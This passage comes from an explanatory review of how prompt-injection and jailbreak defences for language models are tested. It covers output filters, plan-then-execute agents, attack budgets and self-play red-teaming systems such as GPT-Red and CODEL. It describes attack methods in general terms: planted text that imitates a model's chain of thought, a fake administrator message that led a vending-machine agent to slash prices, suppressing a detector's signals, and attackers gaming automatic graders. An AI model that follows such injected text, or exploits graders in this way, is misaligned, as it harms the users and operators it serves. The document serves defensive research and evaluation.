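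This attack set was static, but the defence had been adapted to attacks, using a genetic algorithm to breed separators that did well against variants of 20 strong attacks. Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Nasr and colleagues did not include this defence among the twelve they tested, but their results for Spotlighting, which also relies on marking text, are discouraging. Many of the successful injections in their study presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's. Such an injection doesn't need to imitate a separator, so it should work about equally well whichever pair the defence picks. A proper retest would search for text that succeeds on average over all the separators, just as attacks on randomised image classifiers search for changes that succeed on average over the randomness.

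It is also unclear how much the random choice added, because Wang and colleagues did not compare their defence with one good separator and one good instruction used every time. Used on its own, each refined separator let through at most 10 per cent of the strong attacks, and the average was about 5 per cent. With the same list of separators, the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 ranged from 21 to 95 per cent across five wordings of the accompanying instruction.

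### Checking the output outside the model

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, in a system prompt and tried to extract them. Their automated attacker sent ten messages per round, rewrote the five best for the next round and also tried new strategies. The attacker and defender both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

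They tested an undefended model and eight defended configurations. After 25 rounds, none of the defended configurations had leaked everything. They then ran longer campaigns, which stopped at a nearly complete leak or after 500 rounds:

| Defence | Nearly complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | Round 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | Round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Round 84 |
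| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| All of these combined | None |
| Output filter | None |
| All of these combined, with the output filter | None |

Serious leaks usually came suddenly after many rounds with little or no progress. Similarly, scores in the attack on Data Sentinel stayed low until the attacker found a few partial successes and rapidly improved them. A short test can therefore end just before a defence fails, with no warning in the results.

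The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Neither configuration with the filter leaked anything in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. That should make 30,000 attacks across the two configurations, but the paper gives the total as 15,000.

The filter works because the developer knows exactly what the secrets are. The code can look for them without understanding the conversation, and nothing an attacker writes can change its rules. Preventing jailbreaks is harder because no developer can list every dangerous answer in advance.

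However, the test was almost circular. Deep and colleagues searched for leaks by exact matching, much as the filter did, so a reply that got past the filter would generally count as safe. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the leak would have evaded both checks and earned the attacker no points, so the attacker had no reason to seek such leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses them. Their result shows only that the filter stops exact copies.

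The scoring also affects the comparison with the other defences. The combination of every defence except the output filter let through 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, which Deep and colleagues count as a failure. The worst of these scored 0.10, and a single complete secret was worth 0.30, so the leaks consisted only of the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. If only the secrets matter, this combination also protected them, although in just one run. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

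In another test, Deep and colleagues attacked three models protected only by their default safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three in one reply. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have been better at keeping secrets or worse at extracting them.

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the prompt. If a separate program holds the access token and uses it when needed, the model cannot leak it.

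### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Developers can apply the same principle to an agent's actions by having ordinary code, instead of the model, enforce the limits. In a "plan-then-execute" defence, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any outside material. If a user asks who is coming to a meeting, for example, the agent plans to open the calendar entry and list the names. A hidden instruction in the entry to send an email has no effect, even if it fools the model, because the model cannot add a step to the plan.

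CaMeL is a defence of this type. Nasr and colleagues left it and two similar systems out of their search experiments because they concluded from the design that the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL, so a test by outsiders would be especially valuable.

The protection limits what the agent can do. A user may want an agent to read an email and carry out the tasks it lists, in which case the plan has to depend on the email. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. They suggest testing the defences on tasks where outside text has to influence the plan.

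Even when an agent's plan is fixed, untrusted text can affect the content of each step. If the plan is to summarise a report and send the summary to a colleague, a malicious report can make the summary false. It might also change the recipient if the agent looks up the address in the same report and nothing checks where the address came from.

### How to test a defence

A sound test begins with a threat model, which should include what the attacker sees after each attempt. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score. Someone who plants text on a web page would normally see neither this score nor the agent's reply, but might practise on their own copy of the system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer should disclose the full design and code. The MELON defence looked considerably stronger when the attacker did not have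 its design and code.

The tester also needs an attack built for the specific defence. JBShield, for example, checks a model's internals for one signal of harmful content and another of a jailbreak, and blocks a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers tried adapting GCG to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second, and reported a success rate of zero. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker needs to defeat only one of the two checks. Their attack suppressed the signal of harmful content and the model's tendency to refuse, and left the jailbreak signal alone. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average and 53 per cent at best.

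Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement that compares signals from several layers of the model. An attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded only 7 per cent of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. But they also designed the attack themselves, and developers' own adaptive tests have often missed weaknesses that others later found.

Testers should choose the attack after adding the defence. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, found that the strongest attack on an undefended model was not always the strongest once a defence had responded to it. They also found that a model's most likely first word can lead to safe answers while other likely first words lead to harmful ones, so testers should sample several answers to each prompt.

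People should attack the defence as well. Nasr and colleagues advise academic developers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand and to release them in a form that others can easily try.

Reports of attack results must define success. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 40 of the requests succeed exactly once. The attack success rate is 8 per cent per attempt but 40 per cent per request. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, propose counting a request as successful if any attempt works within a fixed number of queries, with the same limit for every attack compared. The limit can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. When they repeated harmful requests without disguising them, Vicuna, an older model, complied with 58 per cent of them within 5 tries and 98 per cent within 80. For Claude Sonnet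 4, the figures were 5 and 9 per cent.

Because nobody can read every answer in a large test, researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is *s*, and the judge misses a share *m* of real successes and wrongly reports a share *w* of failures as successes, the measured rate is

*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*w*.

If the judge misses 10 per cent of successful attacks (*m*) and counts 2 per cent of failed attacks as successes (*w*), a true success rate of 1 per cent is measured as 2.9 per cent, and most of the reported successes are false. A true rate of 90 per cent is measured as 81 per cent. The judge's mistakes therefore matter most when a developer claims that hardly any attacks succeed.

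An attacker that learns from an automatic score can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their program earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand. A tester should also check a sample of the reported failures, since successes that the scorer missed make a defence look safer than it is.

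Finally, the tester should measure how well the system does its ordinary work, because a model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken but is useless. Luo and Han compared combinations of defences on both safety and the quality of ordinary answers. They found no best defence, but some combinations greatly reduced jailbreaks with little loss of quality. They used existing attacks, so their rankings might change under attacks designed for each combination.

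### Success and the attacker's budget

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not secure in the way good encryption is.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defence can succeed by making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Suppose an attacker breaks one model on the first attempt and another on the tenth. The attack success rate after ten attempts is 100 per cent for both models, but the second is much more expensive to attack.

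They measure computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations to produce an answer of 250 tokens. They plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average computation used per request, and report how much computation it takes to reach 50 per cent.

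The results depend strongly on the attack. With GCG, reaching a 50 per cent success rate took 20 trillion operations on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 400 trillion on the one with 7 billion. With ready-made jailbreak templates, the number rose only from 8 to 23 trillion. The larger model was therefore much better protected against GCG but not against the templates, which an attacker would prefer because they need less computation.

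The curves can also cross. Additional safety training made one Qwen3 model less resistant at small budgets, but more resistant at large ones, to an attack that gradually rewrites the request. A single success rate would not have shown this reversal. The same training made GCG more effective at every budget.

The absolute compute figures that Ehghaghi and colleagues report are doubtful. They state that the figures include judging each answer, but by their own formula a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens uses 32 trillion operations, which is more than the total they report for several attacks. They also allowed no more than ten queries, tested models with at most 8 billion parameters and did not design attacks for particular defences. Their curves may therefore overstate how hard attacks would be for someone who adapts.

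A service may close an attacker's account after repeated suspicious requests, which could matter more than the price of computing. But an attacker who finds a successful prompt can reuse or share it, which spreads the cost of finding it. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that text optimised on a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded for 15 per cent of requests on a different model 16 times as large, so an attacker can do some of the expensive optimisation on a model other than the target.

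The objection has little force against the results for Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search typically needed only 14 queries. It has more force where success took thousands of attempts. Deep and colleagues needed about 2,470 messages to defeat a prompt that ranked the developer's instructions above the user's. Having to send that many messages might deter someone looking for a free chatbot, but not someone trying to steal a valuable password.

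## Training AI attackers and defenders against each other

Developers can use automated attacks to train a language model as well as to test it. The simplest way is to collect attacks and reward the model for resisting them, but the model may then learn to resist only the kinds of attack in the collection. In self-play, an attacking model and a defending model train against each other, so the attacks change as the defender improves.

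### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI described in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how they trained it, mainly on prompt injection. Each contest has six steps:

1. The program picks a task, such as searching a company's files, and a model to carry it out as the defender.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside website, and a place to write, such as one search result.
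3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack and the defender continues the task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.
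6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models to earn higher rewards.

In a preliminary test, an attacker that revised its text after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red also learned to write programs that test variants in bulk. In one contest it tried five variants five times each, and four of them worked every time. During training it often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens, which someone planting text on a web page would not normally see.

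Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. They call this the largest safety training run ever documented.

In a smaller self-play experiment, each time the defender learned to resist the attacker's current trick, the attacker's success rate fell and it switched to another. Early attacks told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's chain of thought (the notes a model writes to itself while working through a task), and the defender followed the planted text as if it were its own reasoning. Self-play produced more resistant defenders than training against attackers that did not learn.

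### How well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition that it had not been trained on. They removed the competitors' attacks and had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the competitors when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red succeeded most often. But the competition supplied the scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

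GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message with false details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. GPT-Red also got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

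OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. For testing, Wallace and colleagues held back the stronger half of one set of attacks, one dataset from each general kind of task, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. These are their main results:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition scenarios, new attacks | GPT-Red, after trying out drafts on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded |
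| Competition scenarios, original attacks | People, in 2025 | None succeeded |
| Attacks and tasks held back from training | Automated | Resisted over 50% in every set and 89% in the best |
| Imitations of the model's chain of thought | An attacker trained to specialise in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The figure of under 4 per cent is an average over attempts, so it understates what a persistent attacker could do. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance would be lower if GPT-5.6's weaknesses were concentrated in a few scenarios.

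OpenAI ran all these tests, and GPT-Red wrote attacks for both the training and the most demanding test. GPT-5.6 may therefore have learned to resist GPT-Red's kinds of attacks better than attacks in general. The human attacks came from another source but were a static set that predated GPT-5.6. Testing GPT-5.6 directly against an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training would provide stronger evidence of general resistance.

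Other features of the tests make GPT-5.6 look worse than it may be in use. Wallace and colleagues tested the model without the safeguards OpenAI puts around its products, which might stop some of the remaining attacks. They also chose held-back attacks that had already worked well, and grading errors make a perfect score impossible.

The tests don't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. A controlled test would compare GPT-5.6 with a copy trained without those attacks. The results also provide little evidence about jailbreaks, images or attacks spread over several messages, since GPT-Red had less training on these.

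### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker that learns only from success may settle on one trick. In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often found that the attacks narrowed to a few kinds, though they give no figures. They therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. In an early run against nine defenders that did not learn, attacks tailored to one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

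Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing. In each of 24 iterations, an attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier judged whether they worked. Training then adjusted the attacker according to

*A* = (*r* − average *r*)/(standard deviation of *r*),

where *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the average covers the 16 attacks on the same request. If four of the 16 succeed, each success has a value of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful wording more likely and the rest less likely. A new kind of attack earns nothing extra for being new.

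Tava ran this training in three ways. In the co-trained run, the defender learned after every second iteration. In the frozen-defender run, it never learned. In the half-step run, the defender learned but the attacker's learning rate was half as large. To measure variety, Tava converted each attack to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the average distance *d* between attacks on the same request. The variety score is

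Σ*d*(after training)/Σ*d*(before training),

where the sums run over a separate set of test requests. A score of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as they were at the start. The table also gives the share of attacks that worked against the original, untrained defender:

| Run | Variety, iteration 12 | Variety, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
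| Co-trained | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61% | 67% |
| Half-step | 1.00 | 0.71 | 16% | 53% |

A learning defender delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it. In the last four iterations of the co-trained run, more than 80 per cent of the attacks began with the same four words. The half-step attacker kept more variety partly because it had learned less. When Tava compared the runs at similar success rates, the half-step attacker's variety was between that of the other two.

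These results come from only one run of each kind, and chance made a large difference. The co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their variety scores differed by 0.16 by then. Three earlier co-trained runs scored between 0.70 and 0.76 at iteration 12, well above the frozen-defender run but below the 0.89 in the table. Tava estimates that defender updates delayed the narrowing by about six iterations, but the earlier runs suggest the usual delay may be shorter. The defender also learned little from each update, so a stronger defender might have had more effect.

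The narrowing probably comes from the reward. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in the full set, and attacks similar to earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work, so training towards success would make the attacks more alike. Tava did not change the reward to test this.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that loses points for repeating earlier successful attacks and must work against several models. Training alternates among the attacker, a defender and an evaluator that classifies the defender's answers. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe, helpful answer, so it gains more from helping safely than from refusing everything.

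Tan and colleagues removed the penalty for repetition, the training of the other two models, or both, and compared the attackers after four rounds. Their variety score is higher for more varied attacks, but its scale differs from Tava's:

| Defender and evaluator | Penalty for repetition | Variety | Success on Llama-Nemotron 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
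| Learn | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Do not learn | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Do not learn | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The least varied attacker did best against the weaker model but almost never succeeded against the stronger one. A developer who looked only at the weaker model's results would have picked the attacker that was least useful elsewhere. Even the most varied attacker rarely succeeded against the stronger model, although Tan and colleagues describe its success rate as high against both.

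Training the other models preserved more variety than the penalty did. This seems to conflict with Tava's finding that a learning defender only delays the narrowing, but the results may differ because they were measured at different stages. Tava also found a large benefit halfway through, which had nearly disappeared by the end. Tan and colleagues trained their main attacker for 16 rounds but made this comparison after four, so the variety might not have lasted.

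Their defenders did improve on standard tests. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the largest defender fell from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with little change in the defender's reasoning ability. But these tests used existing attacks that were not adapted to the new defender.

### Freezing one side to see what the other learns

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents through self-play to resist prompt injection. If attacks succeed less often during self-play, the defender may have improved or the attacker may have become worse. *CODEL* separated these explanations by freezing one side at a time.

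CODEL's attacker searches for injections without changing its own language model. For each task it builds a tree of choices: when to insert the text, what method to use and how to word it. At each branch it picks the option with the highest value of

(share of attacks that succeed × average delay) + *C*√(ln *N*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of times it has tried that option, *N* is the number of times it has reached the branch and *C* is a constant. The second term encourages it to try neglected options. The delay, scaled from 0 to 1, is how long the agent carries on normally after reading an injection before it begins to serve the attacker. Yang and colleagues favour delayed attacks because defences trained on blunt commands often miss them. An attack that works at once has a delay of zero, however, so the first term gives it no credit even if it always succeeds.

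After each round of search, the defender trains on the injections that worked. These are the attack success rates over the course of training on AgentDojo:

| Which side changes | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only, against a fixed set of attacks | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The attacker improved when the defender was frozen, so the fall to 3.2 per cent was not simply due to a poor search. The defender trained on fixed attacks reached a perfect score sooner, but in the final test attacks succeeded against it 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for the defender trained on changing attacks. The fully trained defender also completed more ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues averaged three runs for their main comparison with other defences, but report only one figure for each run with one side frozen.

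They also tested CODEL on AutoDojo and ASPI, two attack suites by other researchers that adapt injections to the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.1 per cent of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4 per cent on ASPI. These rates were lower than for the three other defences they compared, but two to three times the rate in the AgentDojo test. Yang and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and they have tried the method only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

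Attackers and defenders can also adapt without training. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) present an arena that gives both sides written hints based on earlier rounds. They tested one attacker against four defences and up to four target models, with 30 rounds for each pairing.

The target model mattered more than the defence. With the weakest defence, the attacker never succeeded against one target, probably Gemini 2.5 Pro judging by server logs, but succeeded 70 per cent of the time against the much smaller Ministral 3B. In another run, the defence blocked none of the 30 attacks, but the target refused them all. Counting only how many attacks failed would make the defence look perfect, so the arena records whether the defence or the target stopped each attack.

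Most pairings had only one run, and three repeats of one pairing gave success rates of 20, 0 and 20 per cent. The hints were on throughout the main comparison, so it can't show whether they helped either side improve.

### Whether the two sides coevolve

CODEL and OpenAI's smaller self-play experiment are examples of coevolution because the attacker had to find new methods after the defender learned to resist the old ones. OpenAI's products coevolve with GPT-Red more slowly. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then learned from its attacks. GPT-5.6 can influence GPT-Red only when OpenAI trains the next version. Wallace and colleagues expect stronger defenders to produce stronger attackers, but have not yet shown this for GPT-5.6.

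In simulations, coevolving populations often cycle through the same strategies. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing attackers from various stages of training against defenders from various stages. Later attackers did better against almost every defender, so the attacker had not lost its ability to beat earlier defenders. The check covered one type of task, in which the defender must follow its developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them.

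OpenAI's attackers overspecialised when they trained against one defender, and Tan and colleagues' attackers did so when the other models stopped learning. Wallace and colleagues also found that training only the attacker made it better against its own opponent but worse against others.

Disengagement, in which one side wins so consistently that neither can learn, may become more of a problem as defenders improve. Under Tava's reward, the attacker learns nothing from a group of 16 attacks if all of them fail. If each attack has an independent 4 per cent chance of success, all 16 will fail in 52 per cent of groups. Training against older models produces more successful attacks, but the newest model will already resist some of them.

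Attackers can also learn to exploit the scoring. One of OpenAI's test prompts told the defender never to output certain symbols, and an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. Training on such cases teaches the defender to satisfy the grader rather than to resist manipulation. Tan and colleagues train their evaluator to reduce this problem, but their smallest evaluator classified only 56 per cent of answers correctly after training.

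### Updating a model and moving at random

OpenAI has trained each new production model since GPT-5.2 partly on attacks from the latest version of its automated attacker. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. These updates change the target repeatedly, but they do so by training on attacks rather than at random, as a moving-target defence does.

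Redrawing a secret address leaves the bug in place and protects the system only while the new address is secret. Retraining a model can remove the weakness itself, so the benefit doesn't depend on secrecy. But retraining reliably helps only against attacks similar to those the developer has found.

Suppose an update stops each of an attacker's methods with probability *f*, independently. An attacker with *k* methods still has at least one that works with probability

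1 − *f*^*k*.

If *f* is 80 per cent, an attacker with one method has a 20 per cent chance of getting through the update, and an attacker with five has a 67 per cent chance. A random change to a secret that all five methods need would stop all of them until the attacker learned the new value. Loss of variety matters to defenders because, if the developer's own attacker has settled on one opening phrase, *f* may be high for attacks that use the phrase and close to zero for the rest.

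Old attacks can also still work after a model is updated. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on versions of GPT-5 that GPT-Red had not trained against. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier versions as on later ones, so an attacker who used them on the earlier versions would have kept at least about half of their success rate through the updates.

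Frequent updates shorten the time a new attack stays useful, but the model doesn't change between them. OpenAI released its models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 roughly six weeks apart. Nasr and colleagues typically needed fewer than 50 queries to find a successful attack on agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an attacker could find a method soon after a release and use it for most of the time until the next one. More frequent updates would help only if the developer also found new attacks quickly enough to improve the defences in each update.

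Training small models this way can be inexpensive. A full CODEL training run took about 14 hours on eight graphics processors, and the attacker's language model cost about $20. GPT-Red took as much computation as a major stage of training a production model, but OpenAI can reuse it to generate attacks for multiple updates.
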